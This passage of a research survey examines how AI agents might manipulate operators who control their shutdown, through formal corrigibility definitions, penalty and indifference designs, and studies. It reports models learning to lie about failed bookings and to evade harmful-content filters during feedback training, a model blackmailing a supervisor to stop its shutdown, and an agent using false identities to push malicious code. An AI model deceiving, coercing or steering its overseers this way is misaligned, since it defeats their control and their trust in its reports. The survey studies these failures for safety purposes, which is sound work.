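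| All four factors | No | Yes | Depends on what must be hidden | No | Depends on what must be hidden | Only if the lie itself is a harm |
| Departure from silence | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Departure from an informed decision | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on when the baseline starts | Yes | No |

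## Requiring an informed and alert operator

Designers who can't say exactly which influences are manipulative can instead specify the condition the operator must be in when she decides. The agent then fails if she isn't in that condition, regardless of what it did or didn't do. This catches cases that the indifference designs miss, such as an agent that doesn't correct an operator who has misread its report.

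Carey and Everitt call their version shutdown instructability. It uses the operator's own utility, written V here to distinguish it from U_N and U_S. V_stop is the utility she would get if the agent shut down, k is the information she has when she decides, and 0 is a neutral result. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

1. Obedience: if someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, along with any helpers it has built.
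   P(shutdown | do(press)) = 1
2. Vigilance: the operator presses whenever, on her information, carrying on is worse for her than stopping. With probability 1,
   if E[V | k] < E[V_stop | k], she presses.
3. Caution: stopping the agent does her no harm on average.
   E[V_stop] ≥ 0

The definition of obedience uses an intervention because an agent might persuade its operator never to press the switch. Such an agent would count as obeying every press that occurs, because there would be none, even if it had lost the ability to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy weakly shutdown instructable if it meets the other two conditions but obeys only the presses that actually happen.

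Both averages in the vigilance condition are calculated from the agent's real policy, not from the operator's beliefs about it. An operator who wrongly trusts soothing reports therefore isn't vigilant, even if her decision seems sensible to her. A vigilant operator may still press the switch more often than she needs to. Caution is needed to rule out an agent that has made itself indispensable, because vigilance alone doesn't.

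### The operator's side of the example

So far the running example has had numbers only for the agent. Suppose that an ordinary run is worth 5 to the operator, the drastic plan −30 and a shutdown 0. With candid reports she expects

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.

With soothing reports she expects

0.99 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−30)) = 0.99 × (4 − 6) = −1.98.

Soothing reports look the same whether or not the agent has found the plan, so the operator should also expect −1.98 when she reads one. Stopping is worth 0, so a vigilant operator would press every time, but this one presses 1% of the time.

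| Reporting policy | Her expected utility | Is she vigilant? |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 4 | Yes |
| Soothing | −1.98 | No |
| Inverted | −5.94 | No |
| Alarming | 0 | Yes |

The definition can also be applied to the six test cases for manipulation without a theory of how the agent influenced the operator's mind. The selective report, the warm tone and the late message all fail, because she lets through a plan that she should have stopped. The good work passes the test for vigilance but fails the one for caution. The candid warning passes, as does the useful lie, which leads her to press the switch when she should.

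### Why the three conditions protect her

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable policy never gives the operator negative expected utility. The proof takes four steps.

1. Consider any information k that she might have. If carrying on is worse for her than stopping, vigilance means that she presses and obedience means that the agent stops. She therefore gets exactly what stopping is worth, E[V_stop | k].
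2. If carrying on is at least as good as stopping, then E[V | k] ≥ E[V_stop | k] already.
3. So whatever she knows, she does at least as well as if the agent had stopped. Averaging over everything she might know gives E[V] ≥ E[V_stop]. (This step requires her information to be settled before the agent decides whether to stop, as it is in the three-step model.)
4. By caution, E[V_stop] ≥ 0, so E[V] ≥ 0.

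Each condition is necessary. If the agent sends candid reports but ignores the button, the drastic plan goes ahead and the operator expects 4 − 6 = −2. If it obeys the button but sends soothing reports instead of candid ones, she expects −1.98. If it obeys and informs her but has made sure she would lose 40 by stopping it, it is sensible for her to let even the drastic plan continue, and she again expects −2.

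The guarantee is modest, since an agent that shuts down at once and harmlessly also meets it. It is also weaker than it looks, because the example suggests that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can avoid shutdown by deceiving the operator or withholding information, although Carey and Everitt say it can't. Suppose the drastic plan is worth −10 to her instead of −30. If she has received only soothing reports, she expects 0.99 × (4 − 2) = 1.98 from letting the agent continue and 0 from stopping it, so vigilance doesn't require her to stop it. The agent meets all three conditions while hiding a plan that she would have stopped, and she gets 1.98 instead of the 4 that candid reports would have given her.

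This happens because the definition of vigilance takes her information as given. In the example, the agent may keep her uninformed whenever the plan's harm to her is less than 20, because the ordinary runs then make up for it. So the definition protects her from an agent that is worse than having no agent, which is a lower standard than ensuring that her decision is informed.

### If she changed her mind

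Another test of whether the operator is in control is to ask what would happen if she wanted something else. Carey and Everitt credit this test to Alexander Turner, who called the property non-obstruction and suggested that it is an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. A commenter named Dennis conjectured that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

Carey and Everitt vary the operator's utility function and the way she decides whether to press, while keeping the agent's policy fixed. The policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each of them, she still does at least as well as she would if the agent shut down. They consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that she remains vigilant in every circumstance where she was vigilant before. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive for all these changes exactly when it is obedient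 and ensures vigilance.

One direction follows from the proof above. The operator is still vigilant after the change, and the agent's obedience to a press doesn't depend on why she pressed, so the first three steps still hold. For the other direction, suppose there is some chance that she fails to press when she should. We can then choose a utility function that assigns such a large loss to running on in just those cases that she would have done better with an agent that stopped. The same method works for an agent that sometimes disobeys, if we choose an operator who presses on exactly those occasions and for whom being ignored is a disaster. Because the loss can be as large as we like, even a very rare failure is enough for the argument, which is why the definition requires probability 1.

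The theorem does not involve caution. An agent that has made itself indispensable can still be non-obstructive, because its operator is better off keeping it than stopping it.

The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance also excludes a good deal. Suppose the operator who loses only 10 from the drastic plan and receives soothing reports came to care more about what the plan destroys, so that she would lose 30. She ought to start pressing the button, but she still wouldn't press it because she would know nothing about the plan. She would no longer be vigilant, so under the theorem, this change of mind doesn't count against the agent, even though a switch ought to allow for such changes.

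The test does separate instructability from a rival that Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment, in which the agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. This has the attraction of not requiring constant supervision. In their chatbot example, one policy manipulates the person's request and then does the opposite of what she asks. The two reversals cancel, so the chatbot stops when she would want it to, and the policy counts as shutdown aligned. But if what she wanted was simply for the chatbot to obey her, the policy would give her −1, compared with 0 from shutting down. An agent that left her alone and did as she asked would have no such problem. (Carey and Everitt also analyse agents that defer because they are uncertain what the human wants, as another route to control.)

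### Building the conditions into an agent

Carey and Everitt use the definition to ask when the two kinds of indifference would be good enough. For utility indifference they need four assumptions:

1. Every first decision that does best by U_N, given that no press comes, leaves the operator vigilant.
2. Every such decision also leaves the agent able to obey the presses that do come.
3. Under every policy, there is some chance of a press and some chance of no press.
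4. No policy makes stopping harmful on average.

With a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, the agent is then weakly shutdown instructable. Causal indifference has weaker requirements. It makes the agent fully shutdown instructable if the agent's best policies ensure vigilance and caution for every sufficiently large penalty and at least one obedient policy exists.

In both results, the penalty makes the agent obey, but the conclusion that the operator is vigilant simply repeats an assumption. Carey and Everitt openly call this a bridging assumption. The results therefore don't settle the original question of whether an indifferent agent leaves its operator vigilant. It doesn't in the running example, once candour would lose the agent a meeting, or in Carey and Everitt's own counterexample. The results do establish that indifference can handle the agent's response to a press if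 something else keeps the operator informed and alert.

Under the paper's own algorithm, constrained optimisation, the agent considers only policies that meet all three conditions and picks the one with the highest expected reward. If that reward is the plain combination of U_N and U_S, with shutdown worth 4, the constraint rules out soothing and inverted reports. Candid reports still score higher than alarming ones, so the agent is candid. The meeting no longer affects the agent's choice, and a much longer one wouldn't either, because the agent can't sacrifice the operator's vigilance for more reward.

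The agent can still frighten the operator into pressing the switch, because alarming reports meet all three conditions. If shutdown is worth more than 10 to the agent, these reports also score higher than candid ones. An operator who presses the switch every time is vigilant in the formal sense, but she is not well informed in the ordinary sense. Designers would still need something like compensation to remove the agent's motive to frighten her.

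### What the definition permits and what it needs

Carey and Everitt acknowledge several gaps. The agent can still manipulate the operator into being vigilant, for example with alarming reports, as long as other benefits make up for any harm. It can also influence her mood, her preferences or her decisions about things other than shutdown. In their example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant operator has no reason to stop the agent if she is better off overall, so the more good an agent does, the more it can manipulate people without being stopped.

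They point out that their definition concerns behaviour and its results, whereas Soares and colleagues wrote about what an agent attempts. This makes the definition easier to test, since a tester needs neither access to the agent's workings nor a theory of its intentions. But the result depends on both the agent and the operator. A policy that keeps an experienced engineer vigilant might not do the same for whoever covers the night shift, so a test with one provides little evidence about the other.

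The most serious difficulty is that the definitions of vigilance and caution both refer to V, and, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge, designers who knew V would have much less need of a switch. Using harm as a test of manipulation raised the same problem. Designers could check vigilance without knowing all of V, but this doesn't obviously help. They would still need to know whether carrying on is better or worse than stopping in each situation, which the operator's press was supposed to reveal.

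They therefore treat the definition as a goal to pursue with methods that don't need V. For caution, they suggest penalties that favour small or reversible effects. For vigilance, they suggest AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, training the agent to describe the consequences of its plans, indifference methods to remove the motive for lying, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to detect lies.

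Debate looks promising against the selective report, because an opposing adviser can point out what the agent left out. That works only if the adviser can see what the agent sees and the operator can follow the argument. Training the agent to describe consequences depends on the graders, who will reward an account that sounds complete if they know less than the agent. Indifference doesn't stop an agent from writing a short report to save time, and lie detection would probably miss the omission, since the agent needn't be lying. The methods might make up for some of one another's weaknesses, but they could all fail together when a plan is too complicated for anyone but the agent to understand.

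None of them ensures vigilance with probability 1, and Carey and Everitt expect some to fall short. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the reports are candid but the operator misses the drastic plan with probability p. She then expects

4 − 6p,

which is positive as long as p is below two thirds. If she misses one plan in a hundred, she still expects 3.94. But if the plan were worth −30,000 to her, she could miss no more than one in 1,500 before she would have done better without the agent. So a designer needs at least a rough idea of how bad the worst plans could be before deciding that an imperfect method is close enough.

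Because the standard is behavioural, designers could also run drills in which they plant plans they know to be bad and count how often the operator stops them. Drills would measure her attention only to the kinds of harm the designers had thought of, and a capable agent might learn to recognise a drill and report more candidly during one.

### Making correction the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose that an agent's one overriding goal should be to empower a designated operator, whom they call the principal, to guide and correct it. The agent would do other work only because she asked for it, so it would have no task of its own to weigh against her control. An agent told to maximise a company's profits, for example, would first ask over what period and by what methods, and would make sure she could change or withdraw the instruction.

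One argument for making correctability an agent's only goal is that other goals conflict with correction. An agent that wants both to make paperclips and to be correctable always has a reason to look for the least correctability it can get away with. An agent that wants only to be correctable has a reason to keep running only as long as its principal wants to use it, and a shutdown command removes that reason. The proposal also gives the agent a motive to inform the operator, which indifference does not. In the running example, such an agent would tell the operator about the drastic plan because she can't correct what she doesn't know about.

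Potham and Harms propose a research programme and report no results. They plan to try several training methods on models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and to check whether the behaviour lasts as capabilities grow. Their training examples show how narrow the goal is. In one, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the usable tins to a food bank. They mark this as a failure because the agent was pursuing something other than her power to correct it.

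Max Harms had introduced the idea in 2024, in a series of essays that begins with *0. CAST*, and had tried to express it as a formula. He starts from power, which he takes to mean that a person's values shape the world through her actions. Draw two sets of values, v and v′, at random from a fixed distribution that favours simple ones. Her power is then roughly

E[v(outcome) if she acts on v] − E[v(outcome) if she acts on v′].

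In both terms, everything about her except her action reflects v′. This is meant to make the agent respond to what she does rather than what it can read in her face. Harms illustrates this with a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and who orders her favourite 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her power is about 31. If they always bring what she ordered, it rises to about 56. If they ignore her orders and serve whatever her body language shows she likes best, she gets pizza every time, but her power is zero.

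Because the formula averages over many possible sets of values, the designer doesn't have to know the real one, which would remove the main obstacle to Carey and Everitt's definition. The formula also handles soothing reports sensibly, since an operator who receives them leaves the button alone whatever she values, and her values no longer affect the outcome through the button.

But an agent could score well on power while changing what she values. Because the distribution is fixed, the formula doesn't particularly reward changing her values, but it doesn't penalize it either. Harms therefore multiplies the gain in power by a measure of how similar her likely values under the agent's policy are to those she would have if the agent did nothing. The product falls towards zero as her values depart from that baseline.

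This brings back the problem of the silent baseline. Harms concedes that the similarity term discourages the agent from even discussing the history of philosophy with the operator if that might change her outlook. It also keeps the agent from protecting her against manipulation by other people, because her values would then differ from what they would have been without its help. Over longer periods the baseline can create a perverse incentive. If people would respond to an idle agent by building another that would change the operator's values, the first agent has a reason to make the same changes itself.

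About a year later, Harms reported a worse fault in the power formula. The first term covers the case where the operator's action conflicts with everything else about her, and the second covers the case where they agree. An agent that can observe both can tell which case it is in, and the formula subtracts the value of the outcome in the second case from its score. The agent therefore does best by obeying her when the two conflict and making the world as bad as possible when they agree, which they usually do with a real operator. Deleting the second term would remove this incentive, but the agent might then gather resources on behalf of typical values whenever her instructions were unclear. Harms also considered a more complicated repair, and decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale.

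He had always warned against building a formal measure of corrigibility into training, and preferred to have models imitate carefully chosen examples. The 2025 programme nonetheless lists reinforcement learning on such a measure among its methods and cites his earlier work for it. An agent successfully trained on the 2024 formula would also have learned the formula's fault.

Harms still thinks a single goal is the right target, but he is less confident about reaching it. He originally hoped that an almost correctable agent would help people find its remaining flaws, so that each version came closer to the ideal. Even in *0. CAST* he allowed that such agents might instead become less correctable over time. He now adds that a slightly better agent might need a network too different to reach through small adjustments in training. He also expects the visible signs of trouble to disappear before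 the trouble does. Jeremy Gillen, who helped persuade him of these points, doubts in *AI Corrigibility Debate* that attempting the approach would make an early superintelligent system behave better.

Without a formula, the proposal depends on examples. A reader of Harms's essays objected that the examples might mix different ideas of what manipulation is, in which case it would be a matter of luck whether a model generalised correctly. Harms largely accepted this. He would begin with a small set of familiar tasks, list as fully as possible what manipulation would look like in each, and train the model to be passive everywhere else.

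## Penalties, training and evidence from language models

Designers could also use a list of what manipulation looks like in each task to decide what to penalize. They would leave the agent's objective alone and subtract from its score whenever it did anything on the list. Soares and colleagues considered this idea in 2015, along with penalties for blocking the button and for building agents without a button, and rejected it.

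### The argument against penalties

Their argument concerns an agent that maximises some utility function U. It believes that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*, and that they may try to correct the mistake. The reasoning has four steps:

1. If the programmers replace U with U*, the agent expects to achieve less by U.
2. The agent therefore gains by making them think that U is what they intended.
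3. A penalty lowers the score only of acts that fit its definition of deception or manipulation.
4. Any other way of changing the programmers' minds is worth as much to the agent as it was before.

So the agent does best by looking for a way to change their minds that the definition misses.

In the running example, the uncorrected agent expects 17.86 from soothing reports and 8.8 from candid ones. A penalty of 10 brings soothing reports down to 7.86, so the agent prefers candid ones. But the agent might also be able to send a complete report in the last minutes of the operator's shift, which leaves the same 1% chance of a press. If the penalty doesn't cover timing, the late report is worth 17.86. Raising the penalty to 100 makes no difference, because the agent never incurs it.

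Soares and colleagues think the design is wrong even if the agent never finds a loophole, because people shouldn't build a system that searches for ways to harm them, however sure they are that the search will fail. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns the bread. They think it would be better to fix the heating coil, which for an agent means removing the incentive to manipulate.

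A designer might try to get round the third step by penalising a result instead of a kind of act. For example, the agent could lose points whenever the operator had not understood the plan, whatever the reason. This penalty would cover the late report, but someone would have to check what she had understood, and the agent could avoid losing points by coaching her to give the right answers.

Penalties look more useful when combined with indifference. Under causal indifference, the agent sent soothing reports only to avoid losing 0.1 to a meeting. With a penalty of 1 on the familiar kinds of deception, it could gain at most 0.1 by finding an unfamiliar kind, compared with 9.06 for the uncorrected agent. If the search takes effort worth more than 0.1, the agent has no reason to begin it.

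The argument also assumes an agent that searches its options for the best one. A language model picks up habits from examples, and one that has learned not to lie might also become more careful about misleading people with true statements, even if nobody penalised that. Only experiments can settle how far such habits extend.

### Ranking honesty above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the penalties but makes sure that the agent never finds it worthwhile to incur one for the sake of its task. The agent's score is a weighted sum of five parts, with the largest weight first:

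1. Deference: the agent gets 1 for waiting for a human's approval and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down.
2. Switch access: it loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it gets 1 if everything it says is true and −1 if anything is false.
4. Low impact: it loses points for changing a range of other quantities, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing.
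5. The task, with a value between −B and B.

Call the weights α1 to α5. For truthfulness, Nayebi requires that

2·α3 > α4 + 2B·α5.

The left side is what the agent loses by lying. The right side is the most it could gain on impact and the task together, so no task is important enough to lie for. Similar conditions protect deference and low impact.

Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, under every best policy, this agent waits for approval, leaves the switch working, says only true things and has as little impact as possible. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. The result holds regardless of how much the human knows, and even if the human sometimes makes mistakes. A further theorem covers many rounds, agents that create other agents, and scores that the agent has learned imperfectly. It puts an upper limit on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval,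 lies or does something irreversible.

This limit is informative only for fairly short tasks. In the 2026 version, Nayebi multiplies the errors in learning and planning by a factor that grows with the number of rounds. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the factor is about 17 over ten rounds and more than 1,700 over fifty.

The proof that the human benefits assumes Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution in addition to the five-part score, so the human must already stop the agent whenever she has reason to. The printed result for many rounds is weaker still, because its condition can hold only if the task is worth its maximum, B, in every round, and even then it allows no error.

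The truthfulness score in this design doesn't penalize selective reporting or emotional influence. Nayebi models the agent's messages as formal statements about the state of the world and the agent's observations, each either true or false. An agent that reports only some of the facts therefore gets the full score, as does one that stays silent, because neither has said anything false. The model also leaves out tone and timing.

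The agent can also gain from the human's approval. The fifth part gives it the value of its plan if she says yes and the value of shutting down if she says no. For the drastic plan in the running example, these values are 50 and 4. The ranking keeps the agent from lying to get the extra 46, but the agent may still choose which true things to tell her.

In the 2026 version, Nayebi relies on the low-impact part to block statements that are true but steer people towards irreversible outcomes. This part protects several quantities, including the chance that someone turns the agent off. As Nayebi describes it, the agent loses points for any change it causes in that chance, up or down. The change is measured against doing nothing, which brings back the problem of the silent baseline. A selective report about the drastic plan leaves the chance of a press at 1%, as silence would, so the agent loses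 nothing. A candid report raises it to 100%, close to the largest change possible, so the agent loses points.

The formula differs from the description. It uses the highest probability of shutdown under any behaviour by the people around the agent, so it measures whether the operator could press the button, not how likely she is to do so. On this reading, the formula penalises neither report, and the agent still has no reason to prefer the candid one.

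The low-impact part could also protect the operator by penalising the drastic plan directly. This works only if the designers foresaw what the plan would destroy and included it among the quantities the agent has to preserve.

Nayebi's ranking determines how large a penalty has to be, but it doesn't address the argument of Soares and colleagues, which is about what the penalty covers. Learning the score from data creates another problem, because the theorem needs the learned score to be close to the true one in every possible history, not just on average. In the 2025 version, Nayebi describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of gathering enough data and generalising from it, but the theorem's requirement is stricter. An agent looking for ways round the truthfulness score would look in unusual cases, where a learned score is most likely to be wrong. In the 2026 version,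 Nayebi acknowledges that the results aren't a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Written rules

AI companies have taken a less formal approach. Several now discuss manipulation or related ideas in the documents they publish about their models, as Akbulut and colleagues note. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks its model Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant emotional appeals. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses, and should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis.

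These rules handle the selective report much better than a test of whether each sentence is true. But a written rule affects a model only through training, and Nayebi objects that training methods that merge every norm into one learned score can't guarantee the model will follow the rule when it conflicts with the task. OpenAI's rule also depends on the model having an agenda, so it may not cover an agent that sends soothing reports only to avoid a meeting.

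### Training on approval

None of the language models in the studies and incidents below had an indifference design. The evidence can therefore show how models come to influence people when nothing has removed their reason to do so, and whether filters and instructions stop them, but not whether indifference would work. Researchers also couldn't simply add indifference to most of these training methods. When a person's approval is the reward, a correction that made the score the same whether or not she approved would leave the model nothing to learn from.

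Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its conversations with users simulated by other language models. The model already had safety training and behaved well at the start in most settings.

In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it, so the model learned to tell them it had made the booking. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal if they already wanted to.

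The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no different after this training, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have detected the problem.

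Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed in safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This did little to change the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the tests, so it could have given developers false confidence. They also had another language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that it had made the booking and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

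This is much like what Soares and colleagues predicted for penalties. The filter blocked one way of getting a good rating, and training led the model to another that the filter was less likely to catch. The match isn't exact because most versions of the filter withheld the reward from harmful conversations rather than penalizing them. One version also used those conversations as examples of what not to do, which is closer to a penalty, though no version was clearly the best.

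The result also suggests that training can lead a model to exploit a gap in the definition even if the model never reasons about the definition. The model's replies varied at random, some steered users in ways the filter missed, and training made those replies more common. This weakens the hope that the argument against penalties won't apply to models that merely learn habits. But the users were simulated and the conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would reward such steering.

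In Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, the model could distinguish the users who would reward it from those who wouldn't. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when a model can't make that distinction. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on simulated users, with each user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some of the users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the share of such users varied from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in half of the posts.

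Before training, the model told about 34% of the writers who were at fault that they weren't in the wrong, without mentioning any fault. Training raised this figure by three or four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of users who wanted reassurance, and hardly changed it when no users did. The trained model could still distinguish writers who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it was more likely to take either group's side.

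Asking for honesty made no statistically detectable difference. Among writers at fault, the figure rose by about 13 points for those who made no request and by 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong. When the researchers revealed each user's goal during training, the model's behavior was closer to what Williams and colleagues found. It reassured at least 96% of people who wanted reassurance, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else.

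An operator could face the same problem if developers trained an agent on ratings from many operators, some of whom preferred good news. She might get reassuring reports even if she had asked for bad news, and comparing them with her colleagues' reports wouldn't reveal the slant, because everyone's reports would have it. The finding comes mainly from one small model and one kind of simulated user. Zhang and colleagues also compared six published models trained for empathy with the models they were built from. Five of the six were more likely to reassure people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. This comparison is weaker evidence because the models differed in other ways too.

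### Instructions not to deceive

Akbulut and colleagues tested a model in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. In one version, the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques, and in the other it had instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to the model.

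The researchers used a language model to check the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear. It detected at least one in 30.3% of the tested model's replies when that model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was told not to deceive. The instruction against deception therefore didn't stop the tested model from pressuring people.

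The additional techniques often made no difference. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more people's views than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, the openly manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already held, but no better at reversing them. In the health experiments, only the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. Some techniques may even have made the model less persuasive. People changed their views less in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups.

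A penalty on the eight techniques could therefore remove most of them and leave the model just as influential. That wouldn't necessarily be a failure, since the experiments counted any change of view, including one that followed a good argument. But to tell how well they have protected an operator's decision, designers have to check what she decides as well as count the techniques in the agent's messages. The participants had little at stake and no power to stop the model, so the study provides no direct evidence about shutdown.

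### Threats and false identities

An agent can also influence an operator by changing what will happen to her if she presses the button. Thorstad describes a test by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which Anthropic's Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

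This influence works through the supervisor's circumstances. Such a threat can be made without saying anything false, so a rule requiring only truthfulness would allow it. Many definitions would class it as coercion rather than manipulation, but it undermines the supervisor's control of the switch just as much.

Thorstad accepts that the test suggests some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that such tests support predictions of catastrophe. He notes that the researchers acknowledge how limited the tests are. He criticizes in more detail the button-tampering experiments, in which models disabled a shutdown script. Clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in a follow-up to those experiments.

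Blackmail is harder to explain as a misunderstood instruction. But the fictional emails gave the model both a reason to stop the shutdown and a way to do it, and an operator's real emails would seldom provide both. The test is good evidence that a model can use blackmail to stop a shutdown, but a poor guide to how often one would.

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to influence real people without a fictional story to prompt it. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. According to *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), the agent submitted the code under a false identity, with a harmless-sounding explanation, and used a second false identity to endorse it. It also emailed the project's maintainer to press for approval and gave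 false reassurances when a user asked questions, but people were alert enough to stop it.

The maintainer had no switch that changed the agent's objective. But passing the test depended on the maintainer's decision, and the agent tried to influence that decision although nobody had told it to. Yudkowsky's general point about goals that involve people applies here. An agent can start influencing people who could refuse it even if it doesn't care about its own shutdown.

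Levy and colleagues study this risk for people who control AI systems. In one of their five scenarios, an AI persuades a security analyst to suppress important alerts, and in another, an AI persuades an engineer to approve code with a hidden weakness. They asked eight researchers how much more likely such decisions would be if the person had help from a scheming AI rather than a non-scheming one. Their answers averaged around 20 to 30 percentage points.

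But the researchers disagreed widely. In the engineer's case, one estimated an increase of less than 5 points, reasoning that automated monitors would catch the weakness anyway, while others estimated more than 30. Eight opinions can show what experts disagree about, but not how persuasive an AI would be, and Levy and colleagues have not yet run their planned experiments with people.

In a preliminary test, language models judged advice from other models. On factual questions, the judges were generally good at spotting slanted advice if they could read the documents it was based on, but couldn't do so without them. An operator who relies on an agent's summary of a long task also lacks the underlying evidence. Giving her, or a monitor working for her, separate access to it may therefore help more than training her to notice a manipulative tone.

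### GPT-4o

A model can also affect whether people withdraw it, even if nothing suggests that it is trying to. OpenAI had to roll back updates that made its models too flattering. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and users' well-being, treats this flattery as a predictable result of training for short-term approval. One of the models was GPT-4o, which many people used in ChatGPT for conversation and company.

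When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to it, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. When it announced the retirement, it said that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

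The users' attachment therefore contributed to a delay of about six months. There is no evidence that GPT-4o intended this or behaved warmly in order to stay in use. People liked its warmth, and that made the model harder to withdraw. The company could understand this and still reasonably decide to keep its customers happy for a while longer.

In this respect, GPT-4o resembles the agent whose good work makes its operator dependent on it. A penalty for deception wouldn't have applied, because being warm isn't deceptive. Indifference might not have helped either, because people can reward a model for being warm even if no one considers switching it off.
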